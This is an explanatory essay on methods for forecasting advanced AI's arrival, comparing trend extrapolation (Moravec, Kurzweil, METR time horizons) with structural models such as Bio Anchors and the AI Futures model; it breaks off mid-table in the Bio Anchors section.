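# Trend extrapolation and structural models in forecasting when advanced AI will arrive

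## What a forecast of AI's arrival is made of

Forecasting when advanced AI will arrive is a small, young research field. Its forecasts, called *timelines*, are usually probability distributions over the year in which AI will reach some stated level of ability. Forecasters draw on surveys of AI researchers, on forecasting sites and markets, and on quantitative models. People who plan safety research or policy follow the results closely, because work that makes sense with fifty years to go may be useless with five. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, compares estimates from the forecasting site Metaculus for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely an AI that can do most of the work people do with their minds). The middle estimate was about 2070 when forecast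 in 2020, and about 2033 when forecast in early 2026. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and people checked it.

A forecast date such as 2033 usually rests partly on data and partly on the forecaster's assumptions, and the date alone doesn't show how much of each. Forecasters have two main ways of producing one. *Trend extrapolation* means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it until it crosses some level. A *structural model* computes the date from stated causes of progress (computing power, algorithms, research labour) and equations that link them. Users of the two methods often argue with one another, but both methods have the same parts.

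### The four parts

A forecast of when advanced AI will arrive needs a *milestone*, the capability or effect whose date the forecaster wants to predict. It also needs a measured quantity, a rule for how that quantity will change, and a threshold, the value at which the forecaster will consider the milestone reached. An expert who answers a survey with "2047" may have worked out all four privately or may have gone by feel. Other people can't inspect the reasoning in either case, whereas a written model states all four parts so that they can.

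A good small example comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Its August 2026 forecast, by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, includes a model simple enough for a pocket calculator. The milestone is the *Automated Coder*, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company, if it had to choose, would keep the AI and let its human software engineers go. The measured quantity is coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds those engineers up. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the authors track uplift minus 1, and their rule is that this remainder doubles at a fixed interval. Daniel Kokotajlo's own middle estimates were an uplift of 2 at present, a doubling every 5 months, and a threshold of 20. The waiting time is then

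$$t = d \cdot \log_2\frac{U^*-1}{U_0-1}$$

where $U_0$ is the uplift today, $U^*$ the uplift at the milestone and $d$ the doubling time. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which from August 2026 lands in May 2028.

The data on present uplift are inconsistent. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 in a study, but thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff gave answers with a geometric mean of 4. Kokotajlo weighed these results, along with a private estimate of 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole, and settled on 2. The formula predicts that the Automated Coder will arrive in the spring of 2030 if present uplift is 1.04, and in September 2027 if it is 4.

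The evidence for the doubling time is weaker. Anthropic's employee surveys went from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, a doubling about every two months. The authors lengthened that to about 3.5 months because the later survey concerned a model (Claude Mythos Preview) that was above the company's long-run trend. Kokotajlo then lengthened it to 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought the pace was slower. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the forecast date would have been November 2027.

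No measurement supports the threshold, since no one has observed an Automated Coder. The threshold matters least here. Because of the logarithm, raising it from 20 to 32, the figure from the group's larger model, delays the forecast arrival by less than four months.

### Terms and yardsticks

The *median* of a timeline is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is 50% likely to have arrived. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder, for instance, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A median alone doesn't show how widely a forecast is spread. In August, his co-author Brendan Halstead gave the same milestone a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, leaving a 20% chance that it arrives later or never. The model had produced 70% and nearly 90%, but he thought those figures were too confident and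 lowered them by hand.

A *parameter* is any number a model needs as input, whether somebody measured it or estimated it by judgment. The 2, the 5 months and the 20 above are parameters.

Forecasters have measured training computation for longer than coding uplift. It is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For leading models it has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2010, according to CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre. At that pace, the largest training run grows about 1,300-fold in five years.

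Algorithms improve too, and *effective compute* is meant to count both kinds of progress by multiplying training computation by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same ability with half the operations, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 2 × 10²⁵. As the AI Futures Project points out, one needs some measure of capability before one can say how much more efficient the algorithms have become.

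A *capability index*, one candidate for that measure, combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standardised tests for AI) into a single score. The research institute Epoch AI publishes one called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In August 2026, AI Futures put the leading model at 161 points and the rate of increase at 15 points a year. The AI Futures model assumes that ECI is a rescaled logarithm of effective compute, so every tenfold increase in training computation adds the same number of points.

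Another measure is the *time horizon*, which METR introduced in 2025. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. In December 2025 METR estimated a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. This means that the model completed about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long, not that it worked for five hours.

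A quantity grows exponentially if it doubles at a constant interval, as the time horizon did from 2019 to 2025, doubling roughly every seven months. Under *superexponential growth*, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The same measurements can fit both patterns for years, and forecasters disagree sharply about which one time horizons will follow.

### Two methods on one scale

Extrapolating a trend in time horizons requires no theory of why progress happens, but the forecaster still has to decide which horizon would count as an "Automated Coder". The measurements can't determine this, and Lifland and colleagues admit that they don't know which horizon would count, or even whether any finite one would. If the horizon doubles every seven months, requiring year-long tasks instead of month-long ones adds about 3.6 doublings, which moves the forecast back by a little over two years.

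Structural models also depend on trend extrapolation. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report starts from the computation that a human brain performs, but gets its date by extrapolating trends in computing prices, algorithmic efficiency and spending. The full AI Futures Model models how coding tasks of varying difficulty pass from people to AI, and it computes the uplift at the Automated Coder (the source of the 32) instead of taking it as an input. Yet the authors have to calibrate this component against a trend of their choice, which can be time horizon, uplift or the revenue of the leading AI company. Each author assigns weights to the three versions, and the final forecast is the mixture.

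Laid side by side, the forecasts have the same four parts in different places.

| Forecast | Milestone | Measured quantity | Rule of change | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple uplift model | Automated Coder | Coding uplift | Uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months | 20, a judgement |
| AI Futures Model, revenue version | Automated Coder | Revenue of the leading AI company | Tenfold growth for every 15 ECI points so far, with a slowdown expected | A guess at revenue when the milestone arrives |
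| AI Futures Model, time-horizon version | Automated Coder | Time horizon | Growth with effective compute, perhaps superexponential | A judged length of task |
| Biological Anchors | AI that transforms society | Affordable training computation | Trends in price, efficiency and spending | Computation inferred from biology |

Forecasting methods are better described as a scale than as two camps. A trend line with a chosen threshold is near one end, and the three-parameter uplift model has slightly more structure. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), with 8 parameters, is somewhere in the middle. The AI Futures Model, which had 33 by METR's count, is well towards the structural end. More structure lets a forecaster represent things that a line cannot, such as AI speeding up the research that produces better AI, but it also adds assumptions that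 could be wrong. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in December 2025, its forecast for full automation of coding moved three to five years later. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes much of that change to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated.

### What the milestone does to the date

All of this assumes that forecasters are dating the same event, and often they aren't. One example is a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. It asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asked about "full automation of labour", when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply. Machines that can do every task could presumably do every occupation too,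 so the two dates should be close, but the median forecast was 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second.

Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. Respondents may have understood it that way, although they were told to consider feasibility and not adoption. Either way, the wording accounts for 69 years. By comparison, a year of AI news between the 2022 and 2023 surveys moved the first median by 13 years.

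Forecasts can also legitimately differ because deployment takes time. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right, because the first is dating a capability and the second its effect on the economy. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster than electric motors did, so the lag for AI may be much shorter, but a forecaster still has to say which event the date refers to.

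People who forecast only when capabilities will arrive differ less, but their differences still matter. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* when a *Superhuman AI Researcher* would arrive, meaning roughly an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the best human researchers with no AI. All of them thought it likely to arrive in 2027. From the same evidence, they gave only a 35–65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, according to a passage from their post that Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

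A milestone can also have conditions that are not in its name. Since August 2026, the AI Futures forecasts have applied only to a world in which development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The group acknowledges that it had not been clear about this before, and that some members' assumptions had differed from what its documentation implied. If a government stopped the largest training runs and the milestone was not reached in 2027, the forecasts would not have failed.

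Different definitions do not explain all the disagreement between forecasts. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, and its definition included intellectual abilities at or above those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. That is a far more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. Yet a year later Kokotajlo, who tends to forecast early dates, still expected the Automated Coder in mid-2028. Since the harder milestone had the earlier date, Anthropic and Kokotajlo must have disagreed about how fast AI was improving. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes Anthropic's prediction more precise and argues for scepticism about it.

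### Where forecasters part

Forecasters who extrapolate trends think a pattern that has held for years is a more reliable basis for a forecast than any theory of its causes. Those who build structural models think a trend lasts only as long as its causes do, and that AI's growing role in AI research is changing those causes.

Sceptics of forecasting AI's arrival doubt that either kind of report narrows the range of plausible dates much compared with what people believed before. They think the assumptions needed to make such a forecast outweigh what it adds to knowledge of the date.

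The measurements themselves are also disputed. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark trends greatly overstate the length of the real research tasks that AI can handle. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

Forecasters also disagree about how much a new result should change a forecast. After METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, Eli Lifland moved his median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. thezvi agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of reaching that milestone in 2027 at under 50%, and added that many people now revising their dates should have done so months earlier.

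## The case for extrapolating trends

Forecasters who extend trends don't claim to understand why AI improves. Progress depends on chip design, money, training methods, the number of researchers and some lucky ideas. Nobody can forecast each of these ten years ahead or knows the equation that joins them, but their combined effect may still have been regular for decades. If so, the argument goes, the past data already reflect the combined effect that a modeller would have to work out cause by cause. The forecaster takes a growth rate from the data and makes one large judgement, about the threshold the trend must reach for AI to count as advanced, while a model of the separate causes needs a judgement about every link between them.

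### Moravec's calculation

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known early version of the argument in his book *Mind Children* (1988). In the early 1970s he had found that his laboratory's computer was far too slow for even simple stereo vision. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and the field needed only theoretical breakthroughs. As he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec thought the field needed faster computers, and he set out to calculate how much faster.

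Moravec started from the retina, the best-understood part of the nervous system. His later paper *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* spells out the arithmetic. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point of an image. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so a computer would need 10⁹ operations a second to match it. For the whole brain, Moravec scaled up by the number of neurons, roughly ten-thousandfold, and got 10¹³ operations a second.

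He then needed a growth rate. Moravec's *The Universal Robot* (1991), which restates the argument, reports that machine calculation had improved a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century, or doubled about every two years. The waiting time is $t = d \cdot \log_2(X^*/X_0)$, where $X_0$ is the present level, $X^*$ the threshold and $d$ the doubling time. This is the general form of the formula used earlier for coding uplift.

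The Cray 2, released in 1985 and one of the fastest computers of the 1980s, performed about 10⁹ operations a second, roughly as many as one retina. At one doubling every two years, reaching 10¹³ takes about 13.3 doublings, or just under 27 years, which gives a date of about 2012. *Mind Children* was slightly more optimistic, predicting that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

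Readers still disagree about when Moravec expected human-level AI. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a dialogue in which an imaginary Moravec predicts it for about 2010. Others think Moravec expected it only once the computing was cheap. His 1991 paper fits the second reading better. In it, he expects robots with roughly a reptile's competence in 2000–2010, and robots with most human abilities only in 2030–2040.

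The gap between the two dates follows from Moravec's view that researchers need to run their programs over and over to develop them, so the machines that matter are the ones they can afford. According to his history, the speed of the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about a million operations a second for decades, then rose a hundredfold during the 1990s. In those years robots began to do things they couldn't do before, such as driving long distances fast. The timing suggests that faster hardware helped, but algorithms were also improving, so the timing alone can't show how much of the success was due to hardware.

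Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power changed more than his trend did. In 1974 he counted switching operations and got 10¹². In the 1980s he based his estimate on the retina and got 10¹³, and in the 1990s he scaled by volume instead of neuron count and got 10¹⁴. As in the uplift model, the date depends on the logarithm of the threshold, so such errors have a smaller effect. With a doubling every two years, a tenfold error in the threshold moves the date by less than seven years. Moravec's revision hardly moved his date, because newer data showed the cost of computing falling faster than before. He still expected a $1,000 machine with the power of a brain by about 2030.

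Moravec also checked his yardstick against chess. By his measure, chess computers reached world-champion strength when they had about one thirtieth of a human brain's processing power. In a chapter of his 1998 book, he takes this as support, since Garry Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of about 1/30. But he offered this explanation after the result was known, and he could have given the same kind of explanation if the machine had needed a third of a brain or a three-hundredth.

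Choosing which series to extrapolate also took judgement. Somebody who in 1980 had extrapolated the speed of the computers in AI laboratories would have found no growth and forecast that human-level AI would never come. Moravec instead extrapolated the price of computing, which kept falling. That was the better choice, but it relied on a simple causal theory that a falling price eventually lets somebody buy more. He also had to guess who would pay. In 1974 he thought a programme on the scale of Apollo could connect a million chips into a sufficiently powerful machine within about ten years. By the mid-1980s no such programme was in sight, and he turned to what ordinary buyers could afford.

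### Kurzweil's longer line

Moore's law, in its usual form, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on the future, extended the trend to earlier hardware. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he describes Moore's law as the fifth and latest technology to bring exponential growth to computing. His graph of calculations per second per dollar runs through electromechanical relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. In remarks collected in *Ray Kurzweil: 2022–2025 Updates*, he says that readers can't tell from the graph where one kind of hardware gives way to the next, and that wars and economic shifts aren't visible either.

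Vacuum tubes are probably the best single illustration of why somemight prefer a trend to a model. An engineer in 1945 who carefully modeled the tubes' size, heat and how often they burn out would have forecast a ceiling that was correct for tubes but not for computing as a whole. To forecast computing correctly, the model would have had to include the transistor, which nobody had invented yet, while extrapolating the trend did not require anticipating it.

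Kurzweil gets his dates the same way Moravec does. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he puts the human brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second and projects that $1,000 will buy that much around 2023. He expects a machine to pass the Turing test in 2029, by conversing so well that judges take it for a person. He forecasts a "singularity", a rupture in human history caused by machine intelligence, for 2045. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, reconstructs his argument in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* and finds that the 2045 date rests largely on an extrapolation of hardware trends and a guess at how much machine computation it would take to disrupt human society.

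When a critic suggested in 2000 that he had underestimated the complexity of the brain, Kurzweil answered that a thousandfold error would delay the date by only nine years, and a millionfold error by seventeen. Those delays are correct if computing power per dollar doubles about every ten or eleven months. In Scientific American, Kurzweil gave doubling times of three years before 1950, two years from 1950 to 1966, and one year by the time he was writing, which is superexponential growth. Yet he told the radio programme Science Friday that the same quantity follows an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph, which means a constant doubling time. His figures there rose from 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar in 1939 to 135 billion at the time of the interview. That is about 54 doublings in some 85 years, or one every 19 months.

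Over 25 years, doubling annually multiplies computing power per dollar by about 34 million, while doubling every 19 months multiplies it by less than 60,000. At the slower pace, underestimating the brain's computing power by a factor of a million would make a forecast more than thirty years too early, instead of seventeen. A long series can be smooth and still leave its growth rate uncertain, so a forecaster who takes the rate from the steepest recent stretch is assuming not only that growth will continue, but that it will continue at that rate.

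Forecasters also disagree about how far ahead a trend can be trusted. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, an essay from the late 1990s, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave Moore's law predictive power for about the next fifteen years. He didn't expect growth to stop then, but he thought Moore's law would no longer be a reason to expect it to continue. Kurzweil was confident that the acceleration of computing would outlast Moore's law, because it had outlasted earlier technologies. The four earlier transitions are evidence for his view, but four is a small sample, and he chose them in hindsight from a trend that had continued.

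### Legg and the missing algorithms

Both arguments have an obvious gap, because computing power alone doesn't produce programs. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, tried to fill it in about 2001, when he read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He explained his reasoning in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. He accepted Kurzweil's claim that computing power and the world's data would keep growing exponentially for several decades. Any algorithm that could use both would therefore become steadily more valuable, giving people a growing incentive to look for one. Once they found it, computing and data would also become more valuable, which would attract further investment.

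Legg has also argued that faster computers make the search itself easier. Researchers can look through more candidate programs, and more of those candidates are good enough because less efficient programs can succeed.

Legg used a different threshold from Moravec's, based on training data rather than a count of the brain's operations. He expected that during the 2020s it would become possible to train a model on much more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and that large advances would start around then. His forecast at the end of 2011 was a log-normal distribution with its peak at 2025, its mean at 2028 and a longer tail on the late side. Two years earlier he had given a 90% interval of 2018 to 2036, according to Al Fin's (2009) blog post *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*.

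Al Fin objected that human intelligence isn't algorithmic, so faster machines would not automatically lead to it and the field would need new paradigms. Legg had already conceded part of this in his post, where he wrote that computer power was unlikely to be the obstacle any more and that the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms. His case depends on an incentive that he expected to work within a couple of decades, which is a less mechanical claim than Moravec's or Kurzweil's. It also seems closer to what happened, since today's language models are scalable algorithms trained on enormous amounts of text.

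In the interview with Patel, Legg said the first step, training on more than a lifetime's data, had become possible, and he gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. He has since kept that forecast for "minimal AGI", which he defines as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). He expects full AGI, which would cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later.

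How much hardware contributes to progress compared with ideas is partly an empirical question. In a comment under Yudkowsky's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that several kinds of evidence point to hardware as the larger driver. If he's right, a forecaster loses less accuracy by tracking only computing power, but still has to assume that ideas will keep arriving at roughly their past rate.

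### From computing to what models can do

Kurzweil's graph shows how much computing power a dollar buys. Epoch AI counts the operations developers use to train their models. In 2024 it estimated that this number was growing by a factor of four to five a year for the leading models, in line with the 4.2-fold figure in CeSIA's textbook. At that rate, training computation doubles every five to six months, about three times as often as computing power per dollar does on Kurzweil's long-run figures. The rest of the growth has to come from developers buying more chips and running them for longer.

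Sarma and colleagues are critical of AI forecasting methods in general, but they count this kind of trend among the inputs that have predictive value. Hardware economics drives it, the investors behind it have their own money at stake, and scaling laws (the measured relations between training computation and model performance) have been regular. Sarma and colleagues also point out that the field has few resolved forecasts for checking its calibration.

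Training computation is an input, and forecasters would rather extrapolate ability directly. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains why this was hard for years. Soon after researchers publish a benchmark, models score close to full marks on it. Somebody then writes a harder one, but its scores aren't comparable with the old ones, so forecasters can't fit a single long-term trend to them.

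METR's time horizon avoids this problem by rating the difficulty of all tasks on one scale, the time each takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They combined three sets of tasks, mostly from software work, and measured or estimated how long each task takes. The easiest set consists of 66 single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. The hardest tasks include research engineering problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

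They then ran each model on the tasks and fitted a curve to its successes and failures. The curve is logistic, which means that the chance of success falls smoothly from near 1 on very short tasks to near 0 on very long ones:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $\beta$ sets how steeply the curve falls, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon, because at $t = h$ the fraction equals one half. The last step is to plot each model's $h$ on a logarithmic scale against the model's release date and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

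Readers can check the slope from the two ends of the series. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released six years later, had one of about 50 minutes. That is a 1,500-fold increase, or ten and a half doublings in 72 months, about one every seven months. The models in between also matter, because a straight line through many models is better evidence of a steady process than two endpoints are.

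The 2025 paper extrapolated that trend to forecast that, if the results carried over to real software work, AI systems could within five years automate many software tasks that take people a month. The formula gives the same answer. A working month of about 167 hours is 200 times as long as 50 minutes, which is 7.6 doublings, or four and a half years. Second Thoughts objected to reading this as a forecast of AGI in five years, because the tasks were tidy, technical and separate from one another. It argued that the study was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts, but faster growth since then has weakened that interpretation.

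By 2026 the starting point had moved a long way. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at a horizon of at least 16 hours. The UK AI Security Institute (working with the 80% horizon) and Anthropic both estimated the recent doubling time at about four months. Suppose a forecaster takes as threshold a working year of 2,000 hours, on the view that an AI which can complete a year-long project half the time could do most of what a software engineer does. Then

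$$t = 4 \text{ months} \times \log_2\frac{2000}{16} \approx 4 \times 7 = 28 \text{ months}$$

which, counted from the evaluation in March 2026, leads to July 2028.

The 16-hour figure is the least certain of the measured numbers here. It is a lower bound at the edge of what METR's tasks can measure, and METR considers values above it unreliable with its current task set. If the model's true horizon was 32 hours, one of the seven doublings had already happened, and the forecast date moves four months earlier. Saturated tasks affect the estimate of the slope more seriously. When the newest models all score at the top of the scale, new data points no longer show whether growth is continuing at the same pace, so the forecaster is extending a trend that was measured only up to some point in the past.

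### How well technology trends have held

A method that extends trends should be tested on many trends, not only famous successes. The usual test is hindcasting, in which a researcher picks a past year, fits the method only to data up to that year, and compares its forecast with what happened. Repeating this for many starting years and technologies gives a record of the method's errors.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six rules for forecasting the costs of 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy technologies and computer hardware. Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, forecast best. A generalised Moore's law, under which costs fall exponentially with time at a rate specific to each technology, was close behind. The square root of the error, measured on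 a logarithmic scale, typically grew by 2.5% for each additional year ahead that costs were forecast.

This comparison bears on the dispute between the two methods because Wright's law includes a cause of progress (people learn by making things), while Moore's law uses only time. Including the cause made forecasts only slightly more accurate, because production itself tended to grow exponentially, so the two rules gave nearly the same forecasts. Extrapolators make roughly the same claim about AI, that a steady trend already reflects its causes. The claim would fail if production stopped growing at its usual pace. The two rules' forecasts would then diverge, and Moore's law would keep predicting the old rate of progress without the production that had driven it.

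Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, asked how wide the error bars on such a forecast should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift: each year it changes by an average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks don't cancel out afterwards. They tested the resulting formula by hindcasting on 53 technologies and found that it described the errors well. In its simplest version, where one year's shock is independent of the next, the variance of the forecast error is proportional to

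$$\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}$$

where $\tau$ is the number of years ahead and $m$ the number of years of past data. The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from not knowing the true average rate, and it overtakes the first once the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back.

The formula shows how long "a long regular series" must be to support a given forecast. For a forecast 22 years ahead, like Moravec's from 1988 to 2010, the two terms are 22 and 6 with 80 years of data. With METR's seven years of data they would be 22 and 69, so most of the uncertainty would come from the slope. For the 28-month forecast above, they are about 2.3 and 0.8. By this measure, METR's series is long enough to support a forecast of two or three years but much too short for one of twenty.

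These results may not carry over to AI. Both studies looked at the unit cost of products that firms were already selling. Technologies that failed early leave no long record of costs, so the samples probably lean towards those that kept improving. Neither study tested a forecast that a new ability would appear when a cost or score crossed a threshold, but turning a trend into a date for advanced AI requires such a forecast. Second Thoughts adds that technologies improve at different rates, which both datasets support, and that AI may also improve at different rates on different kinds of work, so a rate measured on coding tasks may not hold for others.

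### How often trends break

Opponents of extrapolation can point to famous cases in which trends broke. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous Progress Investigation* (2020) examined 38 historical trends for sudden jumps, and measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier pace had arrived at once. Ten events clearly brought more than a century's worth of progress in at least one trend. These included nuclear weapons, which increased the power of explosives, and an early transatlantic telegraph cable, which increased the speed of sending a message across the ocean.

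Ten of the 38 trends had discontinuities, but the share among ordinary trends is presumably lower, because the investigators went looking for discontinuities, partly by following up cases that people had suggested to them. Many of the series also span centuries, and a break within any given two or three years is far less likely than a break somewhere in the whole record. The count is therefore mildly reassuring for a 28-month extrapolation, but less so for a forty-year one like Moravec's to 2030.

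All ten events were jumps forward. A similar jump in AI would bring the milestone earlier than the extrapolated date. The study was not designed to count slowdowns, which would make that date too early. At least one past slowdown in computing mattered to AI. For decades, researchers' machines stayed at a million operations a second while the price of computing fell. Training computation could stall in a similar way if developers stopped increasing their budgets, even if chips kept improving on schedule.

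## The case for modelling the causes

A freeze in developers' budgets could delay the arrival of advanced AI by many years. Suppose the threshold is ten doublings of training computation away. At the recent pace of about six months per doubling, AI would reach it in about five years. If budgets were frozen, computation would grow only as prices fell, and at Kurzweil's figure of 19 months per doubling, reaching the threshold would take about sixteen years. The fitted line can't show which pace to expect, because that depends on whether anyone will fund larger budgets.

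People who build structural models conclude from cases like this that forecasters have to model a trend's causes if they expect those causes to change. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* applies this argument to METR's time horizon. The horizon's growth could slow if chip production, energy, investment and the supply of new researchers grow more slowly than they do now. It could speed up if AI takes over more of AI research. It could also become superexponential without that automation, since an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon.

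The AI Futures modellers think quantitative extrapolation has a better record than intuition alone, and they would extend METR's trend line for at least a few years. As a rule of thumb, they expect a trend to continue for about as long as it already has. For METR's series that means until about 2033, but they think that by then AI will probably have taken over all the coding at the leading company from the people whose work produced the trend.

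### Lucas's warning about fitted equations

Economists had a similar argument half a century ago. In the 1970s they forecast output and prices with large statistical models, and used the same models to advise governments on policy. The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that success at short-term forecasting was no evidence that the models could predict the effects of a new policy. In his notation such a model has the form

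$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, e_t)$$

where $y$ describes the economy, $x$ covers outside influences such as government policy, $e$ is a random shock, and $\theta$ is a set of numbers estimated from past data. To compare two policies, economists kept $\theta$ and fed in different future values of $x$. Lucas objected that $\theta$ reflects decisions people made under the old policy. Under a new one they expect different things and decide differently, so $\theta$ changes too.

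His main target was the belief that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. The two had moved in opposite directions in past data, and the models treated this as a lasting trade-off. But once workers and firms expect inflation, they allow for it when they set wages and prices, and the old relationship shifts.

Household spending gives a case that is easy to calculate. Suppose people spend a fraction $k$ of the income they regard as lasting and none of their windfalls. An economist who sees only total income, and fits a line of spending against it, gets the slope

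$$k \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{lasting income})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{lasting income}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{windfalls})}$$

If $k$ is 0.9 and the two kinds of income vary equally, the slope is 0.45. The fitted line forecasts well as long as the mixture stays the same. If the government then makes a permanent tax cut, households spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, but the line predicts 45. More data from before the cut would have made the estimate of 0.45 more precise without correcting this error.

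Lucas also had an explanation for why the forecasters did so well. They kept re-estimating their equations and adjusting the constants after recent errors, so they were in effect tracking a drifting $\theta$. A forecaster who does this can make small errors over the next year even though the long-run errors have no limit.

The slope of a time-horizon trend is a $\theta$ of this kind. It comes from years when people did nearly all AI research and developers' budgets rose steeply. Extrapolating it for two years may work well. But it can't be used to work out how the date would change if AI did half the research, or if a government capped the largest training runs, because it has no separate term for either.

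The analogy is imperfect because Lucas's mechanism works through people's expectations, which in AI applies mainly to investors. Automated research would change the trend's slope whatever anyone expected. Econometricians have also disputed how often his mechanism causes forecasting models to fail. The models he criticised were systems of many equations, so a model can include causes and still be open to his critique. A structural model has an advantage over a fitted line only if its parameters stay the same when the causes change.

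### Bio Anchors: when somebody can afford the training

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted to forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI with at least as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Her 2020 report addresses a narrower question, which is when a developer could afford to train one model capable of such an effect. According to Epoch AI's summary of the report, one reason to treat computing power as the limiting factor is that researchers had proposed many of deep learning's successful algorithms decades before there was enough computing power to make them competitive.

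The first half of the model estimates how much computation the training would take with the algorithms of 2020. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, uses the equation

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

$F$ is the computation that the model performs per "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much material as a person does in one second. $P$ is the number of adjustable connections in the network. $K P^{\alpha}$ is the number of training examples it needs, which grows with its size. $H$, the *effective horizon length*, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. (It is a property of the training problem, and differs from METR's time horizon.)

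To get $F$, Cotra started from a central estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second for the human brain. She raised it tenfold, to 10¹⁶, to allow for the state of network design in 2020. To get $P$, she looked at existing networks, which typically perform between 1 and 100 operations per connection each time they process an input. A model working at human speed might process an input between once every ten seconds and ten times a second. Together these ranges give 0.1 to 1,000 operations per connection per second. She settled on about 30, which gives 3 × 10¹⁴ connections, slightly fewer than a brain has synapses.

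Cotra was most uncertain about $H$. A network learning to write grammatical English gets useful feedback at almost every word, while one learning to handle customer calls may have to wait until the end of a call, a few minutes at most. But a transformative model might need abilities that natural selection shaped over generations lasting years, in which case a single training example could be years long. Cotra thought every value from one second to several years was plausible, and each tenfold increase in $H$ means training takes ten times as much compute.

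She didn't choose one value. She used six comparisons with biology, the "anchors" of the title, and gave each a weight according to how plausible she found it. Epoch AI lists them with these medians:

| Anchor | Assumption | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
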